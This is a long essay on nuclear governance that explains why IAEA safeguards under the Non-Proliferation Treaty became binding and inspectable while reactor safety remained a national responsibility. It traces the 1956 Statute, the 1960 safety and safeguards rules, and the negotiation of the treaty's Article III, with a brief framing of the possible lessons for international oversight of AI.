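# Why nuclear safeguards became binding while reactor safety stayed a national responsibility, and what would carry over to AI

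## What safeguards and safety each guard against

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in Vienna in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn it to military use. It inspects nuclear material and reviews reactor safety at the same power stations, but has much more authority over the first than the second. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), a state without nuclear weapons has to let the agency's inspectors count its plutonium and enriched uranium, year after year, whether or not its current government welcomes them. IAEA teams review reactor safety only when a government asks them to, and they only give advice.

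Under the treaty, any state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 is a non-nuclear-weapon state and must accept inspectors' count of its nuclear material. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) admit inspectors only to facilities they have offered. The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024, 182 of which had agreements covering all their peaceful nuclear material. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

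### One reactor, two dangers

Most reactors run on uranium. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element with different atomic weights. Fewer than one atom in a hundred is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily and sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share. Most power reactors need fuel with a few per cent of uranium-235 and a bomb needs far more, but the same kind of machine can produce both. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs neutrons, and a chemical treatment called reprocessing can then separate it from the spent fuel. Enriched uranium and plutonium are the fissile materials used in nuclear explosives, and they are generally the hardest part of a first bomb for a government to get.

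The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Both figures include the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they are larger than the amount that ends up in the weapon. For low-enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 1.5 tonnes of uranium at 5 per cent enrichment.

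The form of the material matters as well as the amount. The glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon, assuming it had already built the necessary plants and made and tested the weapon's other parts. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure chemical compounds of either, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors need to check materials with shorter times more often.

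Moving such material out of peaceful use is called diversion. The definition covers removal for weapons or "for purposes unknown", so an inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium missing does not also have to show that it went into a bomb. A state might take spent fuel from the pond beside a reactor, secretly reprocess it at a plant the inspectors know about, and convert the plutonium to metal at a site they don't know about. Operators could also leave the declared fuel alone, put undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, let the neutrons make plutonium in it, and take it out again. An auditor who compared only the declared fuel with the records would find nothing wrong, so inspectors also look for undeclared production.

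The other danger, an accidental release of radioactive material, needs no bad intent. When uranium atoms split, the fragments are intensely radioactive and go on giving off heat after the operators have stopped the chain reaction, so pumps must keep cooling the fuel. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material may escape from the building and travel on the wind. In *International law and nuclear energy* (1995), the IAEA officials ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames trace the whole concern with nuclear safety to the capacity of ionising radiation to damage living beings and the environment. They were writing nine years after the accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union spread fallout across Europe.

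The IAEA's assurance about a country's nuclear material does not cover whether its reactors will have power, as recent events in the United Arab Emirates show. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* reported that the agency had given the country its highest level of assurance for the fourth year running in its report for 2025. The agency found that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, with no sign of anything undeclared. On 17 May 2026, a drone with a large explosive payload damaged an electrical installation, and the country's Barakah nuclear power plant needed backup diesel generators, according to a statement by the head of the agency to its governing board that June (IAEA, 2026).

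### Safeguards, safety and security

In the nuclear field, safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material and facilities declared peaceful are not serving a weapons programme. Because the state itself is under suspicion, the inspectors have to come from outside, and they bring their own seals and cameras.

Safeguards cannot stop a government determined to build nuclear weapons. ElBaradei and his co-authors compare them to radar, which can detect only what is already there. Safeguards give early warning, and the risk of early discovery deters states from cheating.

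Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and limiting the harm they do. The state is responsible for it. The state licenses the operator, employs the regulator, and is left with any contaminated land after an accident. Outside reviewers come to help people who, in principle, share their goal.

Security, the third term, is often confused with the other two. It means protection by the state against theft and sabotage, whether by criminals, terrorists or enemy forces. The drone strike near Barakah was a failure of security that threatened safety but did not affect safeguards. Of the three, security has the least basis in the agency's founding charter. Hibbs, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (2017) that the charter gives the agency no mandate for security work, and links the growth of that work to outside events such as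 the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Who decides inside the agency

The Statute of the IAEA, the charter that governments adopted in 1956, sets out the powers of the three bodies that run the agency. The General Conference is the annual meeting of all member states, each with one vote. It approves the budget and the choice of Director General and can discuss anything within the charter, but on most matters it can only make recommendations.

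The Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, has the real authority. The General Conference elects 22 of them by region, and the outgoing Board designates the other 13 from the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so the leading nuclear powers can count on a seat. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no state has a veto.

The secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, under the Director General, who serves a four-year term; Rafael Grossi holds the post in 2026. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and they must keep any industrial secrets they learn confidential. When inspectors find that a state has broken its undertakings, they report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board, which is made up of governments, decides whether there has been "non-compliance".

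### What it takes for a rule to bind

Lawyers call a rule binding when international law requires a state that has accepted it to comply. Safeguards and safety both have such rules, so this definition doesn't show how they differ. A stricter test has four requirements: the state has a legal duty, the duty refers to a standard specific enough for outsiders to tell whether the state has met it, outsiders can check without a new invitation each time, and failure has a consequence.

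States have binding treaty obligations on both safeguards and reactor safety. The NPT obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which opened for signature in 1994, obliges its parties to ensure the safety of their civil nuclear power plants on land. Hibbs writes that the agency's safety work, unlike safeguards, does not rest on treaty obligations. He is right about the agency's powers, but the Convention's parties still have obligations of their own. Unlike safeguards agreements, however, the Convention gives outsiders no power to inspect, and it contains no detailed technical standards.

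A comprehensive safeguards agreement, the type that non-nuclear-weapon states conclude under the NPT, covers all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities. Inspectors can compare the amount in the records with the amount in the building, a method called material accountancy. The duty is to account for all the material. The IAEA uses 8 kg as a working yardstick for plutonium, but the glossary that contains this figure has no legal status.

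In 1978 the IAEA first issued safety codes for nuclear power plants, covering regulation, siting, design, operation and quality assurance, and it later added more than 60 guides on how to apply them. These standards are mandatory only for activities that the agency itself assists. For everything else, ElBaradei and colleagues explain, they are recommendations, though many governments have copied them into their national regulations.

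A state under comprehensive safeguards consents to inspection once, when it concludes the agreement, which lasts as long as the state stays in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA then carries out routine inspections at an agreed frequency, and it has a right to special inspections if it suspects that some material is undeclared. It has no such standing right for safety and needs an invitation to send a safety mission. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety report to one another on how they have carried it out, and Hibbs notes that they gave the IAEA no legal authority to make rules or verify anything.

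A right to inspect does not guarantee access. In January 2026 the IAEA wrote to Iran, whose nuclear sites had been attacked, that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that no declared material had gone missing. Iran answered that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards impossible. The IAEA (2026) reported the exchange to its Board. Although the right to inspect did not get the agency into the sites, it meant that Iran had to justify its refusal, which a government declining a safety review does not have to do. It also let the agency put the refusal on record before the Board.

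Safeguards are weaker than their reputation on the fourth count, consequences. Once the Board has found non-compliance, it must report the state to the UN Security Council. It can also cut off agency assistance and ask for materials back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. Any further action depends on the Council, where the five recognised nuclear-weapon states each have a veto. By 1995 the Board had found two states non-compliant, Iraq and North Korea. The Council had ordered inspectors into Iraq to find and destroy its weapons programme, but only after Iraq had lost a war.

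The Convention provides no penalty for a state that falls short on safety, but states still face some pressure. Hibbs observes that Western governments whose firms sell reactors now routinely urge newcomer countries to host IAEA reviews before their first plant is finished, and that if a government refuses, its public may suspect it has something to hide. This pressure works best on governments that care what their public thinks.

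Safeguards therefore meet all four counts, though the fourth only imperfectly, while safety clearly meets only the first. Foreign interests alone cannot explain the difference, because fallout crosses borders and neighbouring states have an obvious stake in how a reactor is run. The 1956 Statute had also given the agency matching powers over both fields, yet the same governments, on the same Board, went on to accept inspectors who count plutonium and refuse inspectors who would judge reactors.

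AI poses two similar dangers. Someone may turn a system into a weapon, or a system may fail in ways its makers did not intend. People who want an IAEA for AI usually mean its inspectors rather than the safety missions that countries invite. Whether AI could have such inspectors depends on why nuclear safeguards became binding while reactor safety stayed a national responsibility, and on how many of those causes exist for AI.

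## The 1956 Statute gave the Agency matching powers over both

Article III of the IAEA Statute gives the agency similar powers to guard against military use and accidents. Paragraph A.5 authorises safeguards to ensure that nothing the agency supplies, whether uranium, equipment, facilities or information, is used to "further any military purpose". Paragraph A.6 authorises safety standards to protect health and reduce danger to life and property, and the agency may apply them to any operation that uses what it supplies. Under both paragraphs, the agency needs a request if it has supplied nothing. Two states that trade a reactor can ask the agency to apply its safeguards or its safety standards to the deal, and any state can ask for either in its own nuclear activities.

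The safety paragraph is slightly wider, since it also covers working conditions and requires the agency to consult the relevant UN bodies when it writes the standards. Neither paragraph applies to a state that takes nothing from the agency and asks it for nothing. Fischer writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the only legal duty a state took on by joining was to pay its share of the costs. He helped to negotiate the Statute and then directed the agency's external relations until 1981, and the agency published his book in 1997. By his account, governments expected that states wanting scarce uranium would go to the agency for it and accept obligations in return.

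### One set of inspectors

Article XI describes the normal transaction, an "Agency project". A state asks for help obtaining materials or equipment, and the agency may send experts to examine the plan. Before approving it, the Board must consider, among other things, whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate. The state then signs an agreement promising not to use the help for any military purpose and to accept the safeguards in Article XII.

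Article XII is titled "Agency safeguards", but the 1956 drafters included safety under that term. It lets the agency examine a reactor's design and approve it on three grounds only: that it will not further a military purpose, that it meets the health and safety standards, and that inspectors will be able to work there. The agency can require the state to observe any health and safety measures it prescribes. It can also demand progress reports, as well as operating records to account for the nuclear material. If the state wants to reprocess spent fuel, the agency has to approve the method, considering both diversion and safety, and can require the state to deposit any plutonium that its reactors do not need.

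The Agency may send inspectors, who have "access at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves the materials or equipment. State officials can accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. The inspectors account for the nuclear material and determine whether the state is keeping its promise against military use, observing the health and safety measures, and meeting every other condition in the agreement. The Statute does not provide for a separate safety inspector with weaker rights.

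The penalties for non-compliance, from the loss of assistance to a report to the Security Council, also apply to safety breaches. Under the wording of Article XII, the Agency would have reported a breach of radiation rules at an assisted reactor to the Council, just as it would have reported missing plutonium. Once the Agency had written its standards, both the safety and the safeguards rules for an assisted reactor would therefore have met all four requirements of a binding rule.

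### The fuel bank and the fight over inspection

The drafters tied inspection to supply because they expected the agency to be a major supplier. On 8 December 1953 the American president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give fissile material from their stockpiles to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. His plan, "Atoms for Peace", would help other countries start nuclear programmes and slowly reduce the material available for bombs.

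The Soviet government was dismissive at first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, protested that the plan would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to his own Secretary of State that Molotov understood the technology better. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent this spread, the Americans could only reply that "ways could be found".

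The United States went ahead in early 1955 and drafted a statute with seven other countries, most of them uranium producers. By then it had scaled the bank down to a clearing house that would match requests with suppliers. In July the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kg of uranium-235, and the idea of a bank revived. By early 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India had joined the drafting group, bringing it to twelve countries.

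American officials were unsure that inspection could work. They discussed adding radioactive tracers to nuclear material to make it easier to follow, but this proved impracticable. One task force estimated that a medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. They went ahead anyway, partly because they thought other suppliers would care less about diversion. The United States drew the detailed inspection clauses it proposed to the group from its own nuclear agreements with individual countries, and these clauses became the substance of Article XII.

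India resisted safeguards most strongly. It wanted the agency to settle them case by case in negotiations with particular governments, and to exclude natural uranium, which India planned to use in its CIRUS reactor. France supported India on natural uranium, and Fischer attributes French reluctance to resentment of American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union had accepted strong safeguards in principle in 1955, but during the drafting it tried to limit the agency's responsibilities and budget. The United States, Britain and Canada held off most of these attempts. But India won a phrase that gives the agency its Article XII powers, including those over safety, only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement".

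The dispute continued in September 1956, when 82 states met in New York to settle the text. Several developing countries likened safeguards to neo-colonialism. The Indian delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, argued that the rule on surplus plutonium would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate any country that took the agency's help. India also objected that safeguards would follow nuclear material through each new generation of fuel, so a country that accepted help once would never be free of inspectors. France and Switzerland found a compromise on the plutonium rule, and the rest of the safeguards text stayed largely as the twelve had drafted it.

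Safeguards caused the only major disagreements at the conference, apart from the question of which government should represent China. Governments fought the kind of inspection that most of them would later accept, while the safety powers passed without a comparable struggle. Perhaps few delegates thought a safety inspector could threaten anything important. An inspector who counted plutonium could obstruct a government that wanted to build a bomb, and India and France both wanted to keep that option open.

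The conference made one notable addition to the safeguards powers. Thailand, which Fischer thinks was acting on an American suggestion, proposed that a state should be able to ask for safeguards on any of its own activities. Some delegates thought this naive, believing that no sensible government would ask for safeguards on itself, and a committee working late one night did not bother to write a clause on recovering the cost. The provision later became a legal basis for inspections under the NPT. Article III.A.6 has the same wording for safety standards, but no treaty has used it in a similar way.

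### The safety rules of 1960

The Board turned the safety powers into working rules on 31 March 1960. The IAEA's *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960) is usually known by its information circular number, INFCIRC/18.

Paragraph 17 applies safety standards to any "assisted operation" that may lead to a radiation hazard. An assisted operation is one for which a state receives materials, services, equipment, facilities or information from or through the agency. Trivial quantities of radioactive material are exempt. A state can propose its own standards, but the agency decides whether they are as effective as the agency's. If the state uses the agency's standards, it must comply with the exposure limits and the specialised regulations, but need only "endeavour" to follow the codes of practice.

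Paragraph 24 makes the state responsible for the safety measures and says the agency has "no liability whatsoever". The agency could therefore tell a government how to protect its workers without being liable if the advice was wrong. The state must report each year every exposure above the limits and all the radioactive waste it disposed of or released. Paragraph 26 requires it to report a major incident within 48 hours of detecting it. An incident counts as major if someone receives a dose of more than 12 rem (120 millisieverts), or if a fault in equipment or planning could lead to such a dose.

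The agency then sorts operations by hazard. If an operation involves more than a set quantity of radioactive material, or could expose someone to more than 3 rem in 13 weeks, the agency may ask for details of the design, site, staff training, operating procedures and waste disposal. It judges whether the state's precautions are good enough, and paragraph 30 allows it to require any others it thinks necessary. The IAEA's safety missions today have no power to give such orders.

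Inspection was more restricted. Article XII gave inspectors access at all times, but four years later the Board limited safety inspections. Paragraph 31 allows at most two inspections a year of an operation above the hazard threshold and no routine inspections of one below it. Paragraph 32 allows extra visits to any operation covered by the standards, but only after the state has reported a major incident or on the Board's specific instruction. The Director General has to arrange all of these visits with the state.

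### A research reactor under both sets of rules

A research reactor that a government obtained through the agency in 1961, with a heat output of 20 megawatts and fuel enriched to 90 per cent uranium-235, would have come under both the agency's safety rules, INFCIRC/18, and its first safeguards rules. The Board provisionally approved the safeguards rules on 7 April 1960, a week after it approved the safety rules, and they became INFCIRC/26 in 1961. The IAEA's *Agency Safeguards* (1960), the version that went to the agency's annual conference, covers only reactors below 100 megawatts and small research facilities.

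The government would first have submitted the design. The safeguards rules limit the agency's approval to preventing military use and making safeguards workable, and omit the safety test in Article XII. Any safety review would have been a separate procedure under INFCIRC/18, whereas the Statute had combined the two in one design review.

Once the reactor was running, the government would normally have sent the agency an annual safety report and twice-yearly safeguards reports showing how it had used the reactor and where the nuclear material was. The safeguards inspectors would have audited the books, measured and sampled the fuel, and tested the measuring instruments. The safety inspectors would have checked the radiation monitors, the waste stores and the records behind the safety reports.

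The number of safeguards visits depended on how much fissile material the reactor used or could produce in a year. Up to 1 kg meant no routine inspections, up to 5 kg meant one a year, and each further 5 kg added another, up to six. In the rules' example, a large research reactor like this one gets four visits a year. The aim was to keep the possible error in measuring the material between visits to at most 0.2 kg, a fortieth of the 8 kg of plutonium that the agency now treats as a significant quantity. INFCIRC/18 has no comparable formula, so the same reactor would have had at most two safety visits a year.

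An accident could have required reports under both the safety and the safeguards rules. If damaged fuel exposed an operator to more than 12 rem, the government would have had 48 hours to report it as a major incident. The safeguards rules also give a state 48 hours to report damage to a facility under safeguards or an unexplained loss of material. Either report could lead to a special inspection.

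For the smallest reactors, however, the 1960 safety rules were more intrusive than safeguards. Safeguards did not normally apply to reactors of less than 3 megawatts, and the safeguards rules' example of a 1-megawatt pool reactor has no routine inspections. Its core would still have held far more radioactive material than the hazard threshold in INFCIRC/18, so the agency could have sent safety inspectors twice a year.

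The safety powers had little effect in practice. The commission that prepared the agency's launch had expected it to recruit safety inspectors, but the agency never formally appointed one. The only safety inspections were a few that staff from its health and safety division carried out in the early 1960s. The IAEA's *The Relevance and Method of Application of Agency Safeguards* (1959) already treats health and safety standards as a task in addition to safeguards, and Fischer reports that the Board's decisions of 1959 and 1960 kept the two kinds of inspection apart.

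### Why few reactors came through the agency

Both systems depended on governments getting their reactors and fuel through the agency, and few did. At the end of the 1956 conference the United States promised it 5,000 kg of uranium-235, but the bank never came into being. Many members of the US Congress preferred to deal directly with each customer, because they could then choose who received American material and keep it away from the Soviet Union and its allies. The two powers were also competing for friends, and the United States had nuclear agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, while the Soviet Union had them with 26 by 1968. Buyers usually found it simpler, and no more expensive, to sign a contract with the manufacturer.

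Agency projects became a formality. Fischer counts only two that involved a power reactor, in Mexico and Yugoslavia, and in both cases the government wanted to distance itself on paper from the real supplier. The Agency's name was on the agreement, but the equipment came straight from the manufacturer, nearly always an American company. From 1959 the Agency gave most of its help by providing experts, training and equipment through a technical assistance programme, and it soon decided that this work did not count as Agency projects or require safeguards. It still required the work to follow its safety standards. But most of these projects used radioactive materials in fields such as medicine and farming, so the duty to follow the standards fell mostly on laboratories and clinics, while power reactors were sold through other channels.

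Most of the American agreements provided for American inspection at first, with the IAEA expected to take over later. Article III.A.5 let the agency apply safeguards when the seller and the buyer asked, and during the 1960s this became the usual way for its safeguards to begin. The Soviet Union required no inspections from its customers, only a promise of peaceful use and the return of the used fuel.

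The safeguards rules expanded along with the work. The IAEA's *Revision of the Agency's Safeguards System* records that the Board set up a working group in February 1964 to review them, and the revised system, INFCIRC/66, followed in 1965. It still applied only to particular plants and supplies of fuel, so a government could have one reactor under inspection and another next door that was not. Fischer judges safeguards of this kind clearly inadequate to stop the spread of weapons, but they kept inspectors employed and gave them experience.

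Article III.A.6 allowed a seller and a buyer to bring in the agency's safety standards in the same way as its safeguards, and INFCIRC/18 set out how to do it. According to Fischer, the agency has in practice required its safety measures only in its own projects and technical assistance, so they have not applied to the reactor trade. He does not explain why suppliers handed safeguards over to the agency but never asked it to apply its safety measures. Safeguards probably mattered more to suppliers because a customer's bomb would harm the seller's own security, whereas a radiation leak at a small reactor abroad would mainly hurt the customer.

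### How safety inspection lapsed

In February 1976 the Board approved a revised INFCIRC/18. The 1960 text had allowed routine inspections to check that states were following the agency's safety measures. The revision replaced these inspections with advisory missions, which needed the state's agreement. A legal study that Fischer quotes concludes that the agency had "waived its statutory right" to carry out routine checks on the operations it assisted.

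Fischer notes that the agency's standards remained obligatory for any operation it assisted, but the new text had no provision for verifying that a state complied. Assisted projects still had two of the four requirements for a binding rule, the legal duty and the standard, but lost the outside check. Without inspectors to find breaches, the agency had little basis for applying the sanctions in Article XII.

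Hibbs attributes the change to the absence of treaty obligations on safety. The agency was originally expected to inspect for safety much as it did for safeguards, but without such obligations it gave up that aim in the 1970s. This explains well why inspectors could have reached so few reactors, but not why the Board also gave up its rights over the projects the agency assisted, where every state had signed an agreement. Those rights had hardly been used for more than a decade, and the agency already had an alternative that governments preferred. In 1960 it had arranged for international experts to evaluate DIORIT, a Swiss research reactor, the first of many such evaluations. In 1974 the Board had also chosen to make its new series of reactor safety codes recommendations only. The 1976 text brought the rules into line with what the agency was already doing.

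By then safeguards no longer depended on who had supplied a reactor. The NPT had come into force in 1970, and non-nuclear-weapon states were accepting inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, including material they had produced themselves.

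## The Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain and why states accepted inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 applied inspection to the state as a whole rather than to the goods it had bought. West Germany, Japan and Italy, whose industries had the most to lose from inspection, complained about it throughout the negotiations but eventually accepted it.

Ireland had pressed the United Nations since 1958 to act against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly adopted a resolution on it in 1961. China tested a bomb in October 1964. American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build one, according to *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (National Security Archive, 2008), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary. In 1965 the General Assembly asked for a treaty with an acceptable balance between the obligations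 of nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Private talks between the United States and the Soviet Union mattered most of the three negotiating channels described in *PPNN Briefing Book* (Bailey, Guthrie and colleagues, 2000). The other two were a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva and American consultations with allies in NATO, the Western military alliance.

### What each side promised

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot avoid them by claiming that its device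 is for civil engineering, such as digging harbours.

The superpowers began with Articles I and II because their wording would settle how far NATO could share nuclear weapons. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union saw as a way for West Germany to acquire nuclear weapons. The Americans gave up the fleet but kept the arrangement that would give West German forces access to American warheads if war broke out. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), from a Russian research institute, calls the outcome a "double compromise" because the American position was already a compromise with the allies. The Soviet Union still believed that nuclear sharing broke at least the spirit of the treaty.

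Article II does not define what it means to make a weapon. Timerbaev (1999), who negotiated for the Soviet Union, writes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that the Soviet and American governments considered a definition and left it out. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, later told a Senate committee that making a prototype, or a component with no use outside a bomb, would break the treaty. He said a state could still enrich uranium or stockpile fissile material for a peaceful programme, as long as the material was under safeguards. The same plutonium could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose, and other governments would rely on inspectors to tell them which it was.

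Non-nuclear-weapon states received two main promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge where they can, with particular regard for developing countries. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Article V adds a smaller promise, now of historical interest, to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some officials in Washington then thought might be useful in construction.

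The disarmament article was a late addition to the treaty. The superpowers' draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in general terms, in its preamble, and Mexico was the first to propose a separate article. A British Foreign Office memorandum of 26 January 1968 argued that further disarmament measures would have to follow quickly if the treaty was to enter into force and remain in force (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1968).

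By the four requirements for a binding rule, the non-nuclear-weapon states accepted a much stricter obligation than the nuclear-weapon states did. Article III, on safeguards, names an outside body to check compliance and sets a deadline for letting it in. Article VI, on disarmament, has no deadline beyond "an early date", no measure of progress and no inspectors.

Any party can leave the treaty under Article X. It has to give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and state which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, but it judges those events for itself. Before the treaty opened for signature, Richard Rosecrance, a political scientist working for the State Department, pointed out that a country could lawfully build up a peaceful programme until it was close to a bomb, a condition he called "nuclear pregnancy", and then withdraw. The Americans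 wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany wanted a time limit. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which the parties would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

### Article III, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection. The safeguards cover all source or special fissionable material (essentially uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all their peaceful nuclear activities, at home or anywhere under their control. The "exclusive purpose" of the safeguards is to verify that each state is keeping its obligations under the treaty.

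Paragraph 2 applies to every party, including the nuclear powers. None may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce fissionable material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards. Suppliers had previously decided for themselves, deal by deal, whether to require safeguards. According to the *NPT Briefing Book* (2019) from the Centre for Science and Security Studies (CSSS) in London, they continued to disagree about what a customer outside the treaty had to accept. Canada and the United States argued that the customer needed safeguards on all its nuclear material, while others thought safeguards on the goods they sold were enough.

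Paragraph 3 requires inspection to avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development, or their trade in nuclear material and equipment. Paragraph 4 tells non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". States that joined at the start had to open talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and have an agreement in force within 18 months of starting them. The option to negotiate jointly was a response to a dispute that had held up the treaty for most of 1967.

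### The blank article

Neither superpower proposed compulsory inspection at first. The American draft of August 1965 called only for parties to cooperate in applying safeguards by the IAEA or an equivalent body, and the Soviet draft that September did not mention safeguards. Timerbaev attributes the weak American wording to NATO allies, particularly Britain and Italy. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, and influential members of Congress wanted compulsory safeguards. By July 1966 Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, was telling the Geneva committee that states without nuclear weapons should be obliged to accept them.

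The Soviet government came to accept inspection for a different reason. In September 1966 a Soviet official told Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that his country's main concern was West Germany. By December Seaborg had a strong impression that the Soviets would accept compulsory inspection if inspectors stayed out of the Soviet Union and the treaty did not treat Euratom as the equal of the IAEA.

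Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, in 1957. They gave it its own inspectors, partly so that outsiders could not use inspection to steal industrial secrets. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply Euratom with enriched uranium without involving the IAEA. Francis Perrin, France's senior atomic energy official, told Seaborg in 1964 that the French opposed IAEA safeguards because the inspectors might come from any country, including Russia.

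The Soviet Union saw Euratom inspections in West Germany as NATO allies checking on one another. The American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, said publicly that he trusted Euratom's safeguards, but he worried that other groups of states might claim the same right to inspect themselves. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, expected a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom". The Soviet Union's allies would presumably inspect one another no more strictly than NATO's, so exempting Euratom could have made the article meaningless for everybody.

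The West German government would have preferred a treaty without a safeguards article. Its fallback position, set out at an interministerial meeting in February 1967, was that the same safeguards should apply to the civil industries of nuclear and non-nuclear states, that Euratom's interests should be protected, and that automatic instruments at key points should replace much of the inspection. In March the Americans proposed a transition of up to three years, during which Euratom would keep its own system while the IAEA worked out how to verify it. If the two failed to agree, IAEA safeguards would apply. The Soviet Union disliked the delay, and the coalition government in Bonn rejected the proposal, although its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, thought it acceptable.

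Four junior negotiators then looked for a way round the dispute. Timerbaev recalls discussing a clause with George Bunn, an American lawyer, and two colleagues on a mountain railway trip above Lake Geneva. The clause would let states make their safeguards agreements with the IAEA singly or jointly, so Euratom's members could sign together and the treaty would not need to mention Euratom. There were two precedents: the IAEA's Statute let the parties to a bilateral or multilateral arrangement ask for safeguards, and the Latin American treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region, signed earlier that year, allowed either kind of agreement. Timerbaev credits himself with the suggestion, but Bunn's memoir, which he quotes, also credits him.

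The two delegations liked the idea, but their governments and the Western Europeans took longer to persuade. On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical draft treaties, with Article III left blank. The delegations then sent home a proposed text, which each described to its own government as the other side's plan. This nearly backfired in Washington because some American diplomats did not know that Rusk had already authorised Foster to agree to it.

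The West Germans called the plan a step backward. On 2 November the Americans offered new wording, worked out with the Euratom countries, that no longer mentioned safeguards on nuclear installations and applied them only to nuclear material. The Soviet delegation protested but gave way, reasoning that reactors contained nuclear material anyway. It still preferred the earlier text. In December a Soviet diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, complained that America's allies wanted special treatment so that they could evade the IAEA, and said that senior people in Moscow regarded the American proposal as an ultimatum.

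Compulsory inspection was nearly dropped from the treaty during these weeks. Two senior State Department officials proposed making it only a recommendation, but the arms control agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, all objected. President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, urging him to accept the inspection article. In mid-January 1968 the Soviet Union accepted the November wording, and on 18 January the two superpowers presented the full treaty in Geneva. American officials thought the Soviet leaders had at first seen the treaty as a measure against West Germany, but had come to worry about proliferation elsewhere after China's tests and the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

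Both sides could claim to have won. Euratom kept its inspectors, and its members without nuclear weapons negotiated a single agreement with the IAEA. But the IAEA could check those countries independently of Euratom, so the Soviet Union did not have to rely on NATO countries' own assurances. The British foreign secretary, George Brown, found the dispute "particularly awkward" because Britain hoped to join Euratom and the European Community.

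The United States and Britain also offered to open civil plants to the IAEA. Bailey and colleagues connect such offers to a desire for "equality of misery", meaning that if a West German firm had to put up with inspectors, so would its American or British competitor. The offers were voluntary, and military plants stayed closed. Both countries already had hundreds or thousands of bombs, so inspection could not stop them from becoming nuclear powers, and the offers served commercial and diplomatic purposes instead. The Soviet Union, which had insisted on keeping inspectors out, eventually made an offer too.

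### Why West Germany, Japan and Italy accepted

The simplest reason to accept inspection is that the neighbours will have to accept it too. American officials preparing for the UN debate in 1968 expected this to appeal to the "overwhelming majority" of countries, which had no prospect of building a bomb and would be safer if others promised not to. It probably did persuade many small states, but it doesn't explain why Japan accepted inspection. Japan's dangerous neighbour was China, which already had nuclear weapons. The treaty would never have disarmed China, which stayed outside it until 1992. In June 1968 the Japanese ambassador in Washington told Rusk that some Japanese thought it imprudent to sign while China had the bomb. West Germany likewise feared the Soviet Union above all, and the treaty let the Soviet Union keep its weapons.

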